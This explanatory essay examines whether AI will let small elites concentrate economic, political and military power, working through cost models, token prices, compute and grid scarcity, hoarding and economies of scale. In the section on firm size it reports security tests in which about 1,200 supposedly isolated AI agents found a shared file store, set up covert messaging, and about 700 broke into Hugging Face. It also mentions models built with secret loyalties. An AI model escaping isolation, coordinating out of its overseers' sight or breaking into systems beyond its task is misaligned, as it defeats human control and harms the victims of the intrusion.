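# AI, falling costs and the concentration of power among elites

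## The argument in outline

AI-enabled concentration of power is the possibility that artificial intelligence will let a small number of people gain far more control over economies, governments and armies than any group has today, with less help from everyone else. Economists, political scientists and AI safety researchers have all written about it, but it is still a young subject. Two funders of work on large-scale risks have called for research on it. The Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* offered up to $4 million in 2024, and Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* followed in 2026. Most versions of the idea start from the cost of large undertakings, which have always needed many willing people but may not need them with AI.

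The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to operate. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, gives both figures in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile of the problem for a charity that advises people on their careers. Workers on that scale can resign, stall or talk. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in March 2026, Hadshar said that anyone who wants to launch a coup or invade a country faces the same difficulty: they need many cooperative people, and this limits how extreme the project can be. (The Manhattan Project is a slightly awkward example, since most of its workers did not know they were building a bomb. They could withhold their labour, but they were in no position to judge its purpose.)

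A dozen people could instead run the same project with an AI workforce, meaning many AI agents that do the work of an organisation under the direction of a few people. The agents would run the calculations, design the plant, place the orders and watch the security cameras. Nobody would have to recruit them or win them over, and the directors could double their number by paying for twice as much compute, the hardware and computing time that AI runs on. The project would still need people to pour concrete and handle uranium unless robots could do manual work too.

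No undertaking of that size runs this way yet. The nearest example is a small business run by Ben Broca, a Californian who sells AI tools to entrepreneurs. He has 10,000 paying customers, expects $10 million in revenue this year and employs nobody else, according to Hindustan Times' *The Rise of Million-Dollar Companies With Just One Employee* (2026). Amazon cut some 30,000 office jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. Its total staff still rose, from 1.576 million at the end of 2025 to about 1.595 million in the middle of 2026, according to *Amazon'da kadrolar daralıyor*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü.

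### Terms

Power is the ability to get results, including results that others oppose. A mayor who can close a street despite shopkeepers' protests has power in this sense. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) adapts nearly the same definition from the sociologist Max Weber. An elite is a small group that controls a large share of wealth, compute, force or public office, such as the generals who command a country's army. Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people make the decisions that bind everyone and those people face fewer checks, as when a president dissolves parliament and rules by decree.

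Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, such as the cost of the electricity and chip time for one more hour of an AI agent's work. A fixed cost comes before the first unit and does not grow with the number of units. For example, 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that training the AI model Grok-4 cost $480 million, which is the same whether the model answers one question or a trillion.

Hoarding means acquiring more resources than one uses and withholding the excess so that others cannot have it. For example, a company is hoarding if it buys up AI chips and leaves them in a warehouse to keep them from a rival. If it rents the chips out instead, it is not hoarding, although it may still become very powerful.

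### Inequality and AI takeover

People often conflate concentration of power with income inequality. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, puts both in a single category, "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". One comment in that category cites, as fairly conclusive evidence, the ten biggest companies' share of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. That share measures market value and doesn't show who makes the decisions that bind everyone, or whether anyone can check them.

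Power can become concentrated even where incomes are fairly equal. Hadshar describes a future United States in which nobody has a job, elections continue, and the candidate who promises the most generous handouts wins. Voters accept this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. Incomes in such a country might be fairly equal, but its citizens have lost the leverage that workers get from being able to strike, because people who live on a state allowance have no work to withhold.

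Great wealth can also coexist with a fairly wide spread of power. The three richest men in the world hold around $1 trillion between them, but no company has revenue as high as 1% of world output. Walmart, the largest by revenue, reaches about 0.6% by Hadshar's figures. This overstates its share, because revenue includes the cost of goods bought from suppliers, which world output counts only once.

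A different worry is that AI systems take control themselves and leave no human in charge. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* classifies the possibilities by whether humans or AIs end up with the power, and whether anyone sought it or it built up without a plan. The argument about elites concerns the cases where humans end up with it. Power could also pass from humans to a great many AI systems, in which case it would not be concentrated. Power can become concentrated among people without AI systems rebelling; *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes cases in which the technology behaves exactly as its operators intend.

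Hadshar accepts that the two dangers are hard to separate in practice. A ruler might take power with an AI army and later lose control of it. Fear of losing control could even deter coups, since people have less reason to attempt one with AI systems they do not trust to obey them.

### The six premises

The argument about elites runs as follows.

1. **AI cuts the marginal cost of action.** One more hour of research, management, surveillance or persuasion comes to cost little more than the compute behind it.
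2. **Those with the most resources gain most.** They can buy more compute, reach better models and spread each saving over more business.
3. **Their wealth then compounds.** Profits buy more AI labour, which earns more profits. Hiring people is slower, and human organisations stop working well beyond a certain size.
4. **They no longer need other people's work or consent.** Longview calls this "coalition substitution": machines replace the employees, soldiers, judges and officials whose cooperation a leader used to need.
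5. **Control becomes cheap to keep or to seize.** Automated surveillance and automated forces do what once took a large police force or a loyal army.
6. **They would keep what they hold.** Given a secure position, they would not hand power back or share it widely.

The first three premises are economic and can be tested against prices, profits and market shares. Amazon's plans for its warehouses illustrate the second. Automation would save the company about 30 cents on each item it picks, packs and delivers, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon plans to replace more than half-a-million US jobs with robots* (2025), which drew on internal documents obtained by the New York Times. Thirty cents an item would matter little to a shop that sends out a hundred parcels a week, but TRT World's *Amazon bets on ‘cobots’* puts Amazon's estimated saving at $12.6 billion between 2025 and 2027. Amazon replied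 that the documents were incomplete and did not reflect its overall hiring plans.

The same premise could also undermine the argument, since Hadshar grants that if AI strengthened everyone equally, there would be no concentration of power to worry about. Stripe, a payments company, counts thousands of one-person businesses on its platform with revenue above $1 million, and their number doubled between 2023 and 2025. Broca lost money on many customers when he paid for a leading American model, so he switched to free Chinese ones. These cases suggest that falling costs also help people outside any elite, although Broca had raised $30 million from investors and so did not start without resources.

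Premises 4 and 5 depend on why rulers extended the vote in the past. If they did it because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, losing that need is dangerous, but the danger is smaller if they acted mainly from conviction or because established institutions constrained them. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, pointed out that retired and unemployed people already vote in rich democracies without producing anything. Hadshar answered that only a minority of the world's people live in a democracy, and that beliefs about who deserves a vote could change quickly once AI produces much of what people read. Hadshar also doubted that checks which evolved "to work at human speeds" would still work at AI speeds.

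Premise 6, which concerns motives, has the least evidence behind it, because nobody has ever held power that secure. Commenters on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* disagreed about it. One argued that a few mildly generous people could prevent mass misery with a tiny fraction of an enormous fortune. Another replied that large differences in power have usually led to callousness, and that most people would not end up under the generous few.

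The full argument needs all six premises, so it can fail at any of them. If each premise were 80% likely given the ones before it, to use an invented figure, the chance that all six hold would be 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. This calculation is too harsh on the argument in one respect, because some routes to concentrated power don't need every premise. A head of state who already commands an automated army doesn't need a compounding fortune, so what premise 5 describes could still cause harm even if premise 3 were false.

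### Who makes the case

Several writers have each worked on one part of the chain. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes about whether scale favours large actors over small ones. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, argue that wealth would keep concentrating once capital can produce without workers. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare states that would depend on AI revenue with states that depend on oil revenue. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar study how a small group could use AI to stage a coup.

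Hadshar's profile states the whole case most broadly, describing three routes to extreme concentration of power. The most direct is a power grab, in which people use AI to seize an existing institution. They might command military systems trained to obey one official, or build a secret loyalty into a model that governments later adopt. The second route is economic. A company or country might grow rich enough to bypass existing institutions, or a government might get most of its revenue from AI companies and lose its material reason to look after its citizens. The third, which Hadshar calls epistemic interference, is that people lose the ability to understand what is happening and act together against it. This could happen because events move too fast, the powerful hide what they are doing, or the AI advisers people rely on favour the companies that built them.

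Hadshar expects the routes to reinforce one another, and the profile illustrates this with an invented scenario. A company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The American government, afraid of China, puts all AI development under one council, and Apex takes three of its nine seats and supplies its security systems and AI advisers. When the president tries to block a merger that would give Apex 60% of the compute for American AI, the council's models forecast economic collapse and the proposal fails. By 2035 Apex's executives could seize the council, but they don't need to, because their systems already draft most proposals and evaluate the options.

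This is only a story, but it shows why the epistemic route matters so much to the case. Almost everyone stands to lose from extreme concentration, including most people who are powerful now, so any account of it must explain why they would fail to stop it. Hadshar's main answer is interference with what people can know. Hadshar also calls this route the least well studied, so the argument relies heavily on the part with the weakest support. The timing is uncertain too. In a survey that Hadshar cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2116.

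### How extreme is extreme?

Hadshar considers power extremely concentrated when a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. Seizing one government would not be enough, since no government today decides everything that matters. Stead and Hobbs instead set three conditions: AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power; they must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people; and the result must become structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

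The definitions differ on some cases. If the heads of an AI company ran the world's affairs for twenty years and then fell to a revolt, Hadshar's definition would cover those twenty years, but Stead and Hobbs's would exclude them because the order turned out to be reversible. If a clique permanently ruled 60% of humanity while everyone else governed themselves, Stead and Hobbs's definition would apply, but Hadshar's would not, because many important decisions would stay out of the clique's hands. Longview Philanthropy's wording, "durable control over the lives of everyone else", requires permanence, as Stead and Hobbs's does, but over all of humanity and not just a majority.

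Stead and Hobbs's conditions also divide the argument differently from the six premises. Cheap action, unequal gains and growing wealth all belong to acquiring power. They count the redundancy of workers, soldiers and officials (premise 4) as a form of entrenchment, because it removes the people who could later have pushed a leader out. They require that someone use the power against the majority, so motives come before entrenchment in their account. A company could meet their first condition by gaining an enormous lead in AI and still fail the second because its owners chose restraint or a court imposed it.

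## What AI makes cheaper, and what stays scarce

### Falling prices and rising bills

AI companies charge by the token, a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models. This supports premise 1, but a token from a 2026 model is much more useful than one from a 2020 model, so the 600-fold figure doesn't show what a given level of ability costs.

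Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measured how quickly the price of reaching a given score on six benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) had fallen over three years. The price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of early 2023, on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $25 in a year and about 63 cents a year later. For other scores, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last.

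A newer estimate is far lower. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) adjusts models' posted prices for their benchmark scores and reports a fall that works out at roughly 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The average posted price rose by about 7% a year over the same period, so the whole decline in adjusted prices comes from models getting better.

The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching a fixed score, whereas the newer index reflects all the benchmarked models on sale, including expensive new ones. A company that only wants last year's quality of translation can switch to whichever model now provides it most cheaply, so its price falls at closer to the rate Epoch AI found. A company that insists on the newest model doesn't get those savings. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that running the best available model through a benchmark costs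 3 to 18 times more each year, even while the price per token falls. The newest models tend to be larger and write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

Prices for top AI models have come down a little in 2026. In June the AI company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, less than half the price of its earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept those prices for its September model but charged 75% less to reread text the model had already processed, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. Fable 5.2 followed in November at $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

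Companies' AI bills have grown even as prices have fallen. IT Masters Mag's *OpenAI gasta $7,000 dólares al día por investigador en tokens* reports that the average price of a million tokens fell from over $2 in June 2026 to 99 cents in early September. It also reports that Uber, which had strongly encouraged staff to use AI, spent its annual AI budget in four months and then imposed spending limits. The consulting firm Accenture tried to curb employees' use of AI for tasks like turning PDFs into slides.

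Halving the price of tokens lowers a company's bill only if its use less than doubles. A company that uses three times as many tokens at half the price pays 50% more. When tokens get cheaper, people find new uses for them, such as Accenture's slides, and many of the new uses need far more tokens than the old ones. An agent that spends a day on a piece of software, for example, repeatedly reads files, writes code, runs it and reads the error messages. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand such agents.

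AI's total electricity use is also rising, even as each task needs less. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the energy needed per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. But video generation, long reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer, and AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons similarly observed that more efficient steam engines were raising Britain's coal consumption.

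These bills matter because premise 1 is about marginal cost. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that when a model does better by thinking for longer, its user pays for the extra thinking every time, whereas training is paid for once. Epoch AI replied that this burden may not last, since the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls so fast. Both points can be true, because the best work AI can do at a given moment may have a substantial marginal cost and still become cheap a year or two later.

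### How much work agents can do

Cheap tokens matter little unless AI can do useful work with them. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, which clients had paid for, at least as well as a human professional. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, up from 17.9% for its September predecessor. The score more than doubled in about ten weeks, while the price per token fell by a fifth. The cost per finished project may not have fallen as much, because Fable 5.2 reached its score at a high effort setting, which normally uses more tokens.

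AI companies' own research shows a similar rise. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the software that serves models to users.

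With a success rate of 46%, somebody also has to check the results to find the 54% that failed. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attempt at a three-hour task costs $10 in tokens and an expert on $100 an hour needs half an hour to check it. Each attempt then costs $60, and each usable result costs about $130, well below the $300 the expert would charge to do the job. If tokens became free, the cost would only fall to about $109, because most of it is for the expert's time. For work like this, better agents and faster checking would save more than cheaper tokens.

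OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents worth using. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, or about $600,000 over a 250-day working year. OpenAI's real cost is probably lower, since it doesn't pay list price for its own models. The daily figure was $1,500 in September, and just over $600 in mid-August according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The trade was hypothetical, and people who like a tool may overstate what they would sacrifice for it. Still, the 40% answer suggests that these researchers already see agents as a replacement for a good deal of human labour.

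Premise 1 is therefore largely correct for work done on a computer, and becoming more so, but it is much weaker for manual work.

### What cheapness does to an advantage

A fall in cost helps everyone who pays it, so it doesn't necessarily put the strong further ahead. A small model with invented numbers shows what else has to be true for that to happen. Suppose q actions cost F + cq, where F is the fixed cost and c is the marginal cost. A rich actor has a budget of 1,000 and a poor one has 10. Each spends its whole budget, so an actor with budget B takes (B − F)/c actions, or none if the budget doesn't cover the fixed cost.

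With no fixed cost and a cost per action of c = 1, the rich actor takes 1,000 actions and the poor actor takes 10. If AI cuts c to 0.01, both take 100 times as many actions, so the ratio between them is still 100 to 1. The table shows how the result changes under the other conditions.

| Condition | Rich actor's actions | Poor actor's actions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = 0, c = 1 (before AI) | 1,000 | 10 | 100 to 1 |
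| F = 0, c = 0.01 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 to 1 |
| F = 9, c = 0.01 | 99,100 | 100 | 991 to 1 |
| F = 20, c = 0.01 | 98,000 | 0 | poor actor shut out |
| F = 0, only the rich actor gets c = 0.01 | 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 to 1 |
| F = 0, c = 0.01, at most 500 actions are useful | 500 | 500 | equal |

A fixed cost of 9 takes nine-tenths of the poor actor's budget but is trivial to the rich actor, so the ratio becomes 991 to 1. This holds at any marginal cost, because c cancels out when one actor's total is divided by the other's. With a fixed cost of 20, the poor actor can't act at all, however cheap each action becomes. The ceiling narrows the gap. Before the cut, the rich actor could take all 500 useful actions and the poor actor only 10; after it, both can take all 500.

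Fixed costs and unequal access, rather than low prices alone, concentrate power. They matter most where doing more of something always remains useful. A household needs only one tax return a year, so cheap tax advice narrows the gap between it and a millionaire. By contrast, two campaigns competing for the same voters may both find a use for every extra message they can afford.

Some projects, though, yield nothing until they are complete. If a project takes 50,000 actions, neither actor can afford it at c = 1. At c = 0.01 the rich actor can finish it and the poor actor can't, so the fall in cost gives the rich actor a power nobody had before. If c falls further, to 0.0002, the poor actor can finish it too. Falling costs could therefore widen a gap for some years before closing it, and a lot could happen in that time.

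In the AI market, the fixed cost F depends on what someone wants to do. Someone who rents Fable 5.2 by the token pays almost no fixed cost and gets the same model as a large company. Someone who wants to own a leading model must first pay for a training run like Grok-4's, and cheaper tokens don't remove that cost. The consultancy Gartner (2026) forecasts that by 2030 running a very large model will cost its provider over 90% less than in 2025, but it doesn't expect this to give everyone access to frontier models. Open-weight models reduce the fixed cost for people who can make do without the newest model.

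Access is already somewhat unequal. Anthropic offers its Mythos models, which have fewer restrictions on sensitive work, only to vetted partners in fields like cybersecurity and the life sciences. Any customer can pay double to run Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times faster. Use can be very unequal even among people with the same access. OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of AI a day in October, almost ten times the median.

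### How much an owner would hold

Cheaper management could also make it worthwhile to own more property. Each extra mine, warehouse or block of flats costs money to acquire, manage and guard, so a sensible owner stops adding units when the next one is worth less than it costs. Suppose an owner who already holds R units values one more at 100/R, and each unit costs k. The owner keeps adding units until 100/R = k, which gives R = 100/k. At k = 1, the owner holds 100 units. If AI managers and automated guards cut k to 0.01, the owner holds 10,000.

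The hundredfold increase depends on the shape of the value curve, and 100/R is a generous assumption because it never reaches zero. If the value of one more unit fell as 100/R², the same cut in cost would only raise holdings from 10 to 100. If the owner had no use for more than 200 units, holdings would stop at 200. For food or houses that one person uses, the value of one more must soon fall to almost nothing. It may fall much more slowly for things that bring status, security or influence over others.

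The condition covers any accumulation, including by an owner who rents out all 10,000 units. Accumulation is hoarding when the extra units are valuable because other people can't have them. For example, a company might buy a second harbour it has no direct use for to stop a competitor from landing goods there.

The model leaves out rivals, the law, and the rise in price as people buy. Suppose ten identical owners compete for 1,000 plots of land. The Rth plot is worth 100/R to each owner, and managing a plot costs 0.5. Each owner ends up with 100 plots, and since the hundredth is worth 1, the price of a plot settles at 0.5. If AI cuts the management cost to 0.005 for everybody, each owner still holds 100 plots, but the price rises to 0.995. The entire saving goes to whoever owned the land before the price rose.

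If only one of the ten owners gets cheap management, that owner's holdings rise to about 170 plots, far short of 10,000, and the others' fall to about 92 each. Law can also limit holdings. In the simple version of the model, a tax of 0.99 on each unit would bring the cost back to 1 and holdings back to 100.

### What stays scarce

The same thing happens outside the model when production needs several inputs and only one becomes cheap. If AI can design a hundred factories in an afternoon, the owner of the one suitable site with a power line can charge more for it. Economists call this extra income rent. It is payment for controlling something scarce, beyond what was needed to produce it. The scarce inputs to AI itself are chips, memory, electricity and places to put the hardware.

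All of these are in short supply. In its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, the IEA names advanced chip packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into one unit), memory chips and power equipment as the main supply bottlenecks. It expects them to persist for years, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). In an earlier report, the IEA said the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on, had begun in the previous six months, and it expected the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. The newsletter *The IEA Weighs in* lists the waiting times from that report: one to two years for high-end memory, two to three for transformers and five for gas turbines.

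Electricity grids take even longer to expand. Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the grids there can currently support, and the IEA expects some of them never to be built. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* puts the capacity of the world's data centres at 120 gigawatts, with another 120 due by the end of the decade. A renewable power plant takes one to five years to complete, and transmission work can take three to five times as long. Some developers have tried to avoid waiting for the grid by generating power on site, but only 5.6 of the 70 gigawatts proposed at data centres are under construction.

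Share prices offer some evidence that value is moving to the scarce inputs. The IEA studied how markets had reacted to AI and found no general benefit for energy companies, but it found that the valuations of gas turbine and electrical equipment makers had become more closely tied to AI.

Many countries have mineral ores, but refined minerals are scarce because refining is concentrated in one country and new refineries are slow to build. China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average market share of 70%, according to the IEA figures in Down To Earth's *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025). More than half of these minerals are subject to trade restrictions.

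Scarcity can also work against concentration. The firms that own AI models mostly don't own the memory factories, the grids or the minerals, so part of the gain goes to other people, although some of those people are also a small elite. Scarce inputs also keep companies dependent on outsiders who can refuse them. A company can replace its programmers with agents, but it still needs a site, and the IEA reports that communities are pushing back against data centres. It also needs lenders, since the IEA finds that these investments have become too large for companies to fund from their own balance sheets.

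### Hoarding or ordinary investment?

Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports Bloomberg's count of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed to spend. About $1.3 trillion is for leases, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. Alphabet alone has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. The total includes some spending unrelated to data centres, such as content deals at Alphabet and Amazon. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) gives a similar figure from the bank Morgan Stanley, but for seven companies. The two counts overlap, so they can't be added together.

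So far there is little sign that the companies spending these sums are withholding the computing power they buy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent it to anyone who pays, and Meta plans to do the same, according to *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026). Customers have already ordered much of the new capacity. *Ookla*, an IEEE ComSoc blog post, puts the big cloud providers' order books at about $2 trillion, with OpenAI and Anthropic accounting for over half. Some of these providers have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the orders weaker evidence of demand, but they are still evidence that the providers don't intend to keep the machines idle.

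The waiting times give companies an ordinary reason to buy early. If a gas turbine takes five years to arrive, a company that expects to need one in 2031 has to order it now, whether it wants to shut out its rivals or just keep its servers running. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, compares the present spending with the early years of the company's cloud business, when Amazon built for years before demand caught up. According to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*, the earlier effort cost only a fraction as much.

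The buyers are also taking a considerable risk. Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than they bring in. Oracle's data centre leases generally run for 15 to 19 years, and Oracle has warned that its customers might not stay that long, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI data-center race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026). If demand falls short, the five companies will be paying for buildings they can't easily get rid of. The spending looks like a very large bet on future customers. A company trying to starve its competitors could run the same losses, but it would have little reason to rent them its machines.

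Chips are a poor thing to hoard because they lose value whenever better ones appear. Land and grid connections hold their value much better, and grid connections are the closest thing to a hoarded resource in the present boom. The IEA notes that data centres often reserve more grid capacity than they need at first, then add servers gradually. Until they use that capacity, it may be unavailable to anyone else. This doesn't prove that developers intend to exclude others, since a developer who expects to grow would reserve extra capacity anyway.

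An ordinary investment can still exclude people. If five companies hold long leases on most of the good sites in a region, a newcomer in 2035 has to outbid them, rent from them or build somewhere worse. In the terms of the earlier model, the leases have raised F for everyone who comes later, whether or not the tenants intended it. For now, the commitments belong to several fierce competitors, which limits the danger. The danger would grow if they merged, or if one of them bought the others' leases after a crash.

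### Claiming resources early

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe a version of this worry that is more about the future than the present. They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade and then speed up physical industry. In one of their examples, a $100,000 robot does $250,000 of manual work a year and needs $25,000 of upkeep, so it pays for itself in less than six months. If owners keep spending the income on more robots, industry could double within months. Sites and materials that look ordinary today would then become extremely valuable.

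A country or company that foresaw this could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. It could sign exclusive deals for rare earths and chip materials, or buy the best sites for power stations before their owners understood what they were worth. It could build solar farms on the high seas or in space, where nobody owns the site and the law is unclear. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a leader could file patents on an unprecedented scale and use its temporary influence to shape regulation in its favour.

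Their historical comparison is Russia, whose territory grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better weapons. The Russian state has collapsed more than once since then but still draws much of its strength from that land. Space offers far more resources, since Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Whoever first built industry beyond Earth could therefore come to dominate everyone else without fighting them or making them poorer. Latecomers would also have to launch against Earth's gravity to challenge industry already in orbit.

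For sites and minerals on Earth, the argument depends on the leader knowing something that sellers don't. A landowner who also expects an industrial boom will ask for a boom price, so the leader gains little by buying early. In 2026 that expectation is largely public. Turbine makers' share prices move with AI, and developers are already competing for grid connections. An AI company might still know privately how soon its systems will be able to run a factory, and that knowledge could be worth a great deal. But the company would have to buy quietly, and the press tends to report orders as large as those of the last year.

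The case for securing minerals has another weakness. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in the same paper that shortages of materials are unlikely to hold industry back for long. In their example, a hundredfold increase in the world's energy supply from solar power would take about 20 billion tons of copper, while known and estimated deposits come to less than 7 billion. But the Earth's crust contains more than 100 trillion tons in lower concentrations, so better mining could supply the rest, and they find it hard to name any valuable mineral that people have ever used up. Anyone who cornered the market in copper or rare earths would therefore probably not hold it forever, but they might not need to. In a world that changes as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, controlling the refineries for five years could be long enough to settle who leads afterwards.

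The high seas and space are a stronger case because they lack the main check on holdings in the land example, sellers who can raise the price as the leader takes more. The remaining checks are law and other countries' willingness to enforce it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but it doesn't settle whether a company may own what it mines there. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a clear prohibition on exclusive grabs would make other countries more likely to step in, and that those countries would have to act while they were still strong enough to succeed.

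## Whether cheap action favours the strong

Only an actor that already has a lead can claim land or orbits ahead of everyone else. Premise 2, the claim that those with the most resources gain the most when AI makes action cheaper, is a reason to expect such a lead. Whether it is right depends on two opposing forces, economies of scale and diffusion. With economies of scale, an actor with twice the resources gets more than twice the results. Diffusion is the spread of a technology, and of control over it, from its first holders to others.

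### How a lead grows

Buterin's essay *Balance of power* (December 2025) starts from economies of scale. If a company with twice its rival's resources makes more than twice the progress, it begins the next year slightly more than twice as large. Its lead grows each year, so even a small lead eventually becomes a commanding one. On this reasoning, one company or country should have come to dominate the rest long ago.

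Buterin argues that three things held large actors back. Running anything far away was expensive. Large organisations had to coordinate thousands of people, who misunderstand one another and have aims of their own. Know-how spread because workers changed employers and competitors copied what they saw.

Buterin thinks the last two brakes are weakening. Automation removes much of the work of coordinating people, because fewer people are involved. Closed products let more people use a technology without giving them control over it. A customer can use a closed AI model but cannot inspect it, alter it or keep it running if the owner withdraws it.

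An example with invented numbers shows how these forces interact. A leader starts with 200 units of resources and a follower with 100. Under proportional growth, both grow 10% a year. Under increasing returns, an actor with 100 units grows 10% a year, and each doubling of its size adds two percentage points to that rate. The leader therefore gains 24 units in the first year and the follower 10, so twice the resources produce 2.4 times the gain. In the last two rows, the follower also closes part of the gap each year by copying the leader.

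| Condition | Ratio at start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional growth | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Increasing returns | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Increasing returns, follower copies 2% of the gap a year | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Increasing returns, follower copies 10% of the gap a year | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The returns to scale are mild here, so even fairly slow copying is enough to stop the lead from growing. If the returns were stronger, copying would have to be faster to offset them. Buterin worries that automation strengthens the returns while closed products slow copying, both of which make the lead more likely to grow.

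### Would AI remove the limit on size?

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) presents a formal model of the coordination cost. It addresses the economist Ronald Coase's question of why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone. In the paper's worked example, output per worker rises at first as people specialise, then falls as they spend more effort keeping up with each other. The best size for a firm is 1.75/(1 − y) − 1, where y measures how well its members coordinate. At y = 0.75 the best size is 6 workers, at 0.95 it is 34, and at 0.99 it is 174. Once y passes 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one.

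That formula doesn't include skill at the work itself, so more competent agents raise output at every firm size without changing the best size. A cleverer model favours large firms in this example only if it also coordinates better. If it does, and y passes 1, a single giant AI firm takes over any market that is large enough. In a small market, demand runs out before a giant firm can use its advantage, so firms of human specialists survive.

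AI might pass that threshold, because copies of one model share the same knowledge, can hand over complete files and have no careers to protect. So far, though, they coordinate badly. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and an OpenAI researcher's estimate that teamwork between agents accounts for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs. They also describe security tests in July 2026 in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared store of files, improvised a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents coordinated on an impressive scale, but no employer could use that coordination because they weren't doing the work they had been assigned.

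Even good coordination might not make firms larger. A company makes something itself when that is cheaper than finding, contracting and checking a supplier, and AI lowers the cost of dealing with suppliers too. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that firms will shrink for this reason, but that large ones would gain where they don't constantly have to adapt. Smaller firms wouldn't necessarily disperse power, however, because many of them could rent the same closed model and depend on its owner.

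### Who sells AI and who owns the machines

Companies that sell AI benefit from economies of scale. Training Grok-4 cost an estimated $480 million. To recover that much, a company with a million customers needs $480 from each, while a company with 100 million needs $4.80. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives this as one reason to expect a few companies to dominate. Competition adds to the difficulty for small sellers because it pushes prices towards marginal cost, and a company that charges only that never recovers the cost of training. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes AI companies as already in this position. Those that can't sustain the losses leave the market or find a richer partner.

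Market shares are less concentrated than this reasoning suggests. Du used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of sellers' percentage shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. The score for the market in running language models was 4,558 in early 2023 and fell by 54% in three years. OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%, and the Chinese company DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% in 18 months. The four largest sellers still held 81%, down from about 95%.

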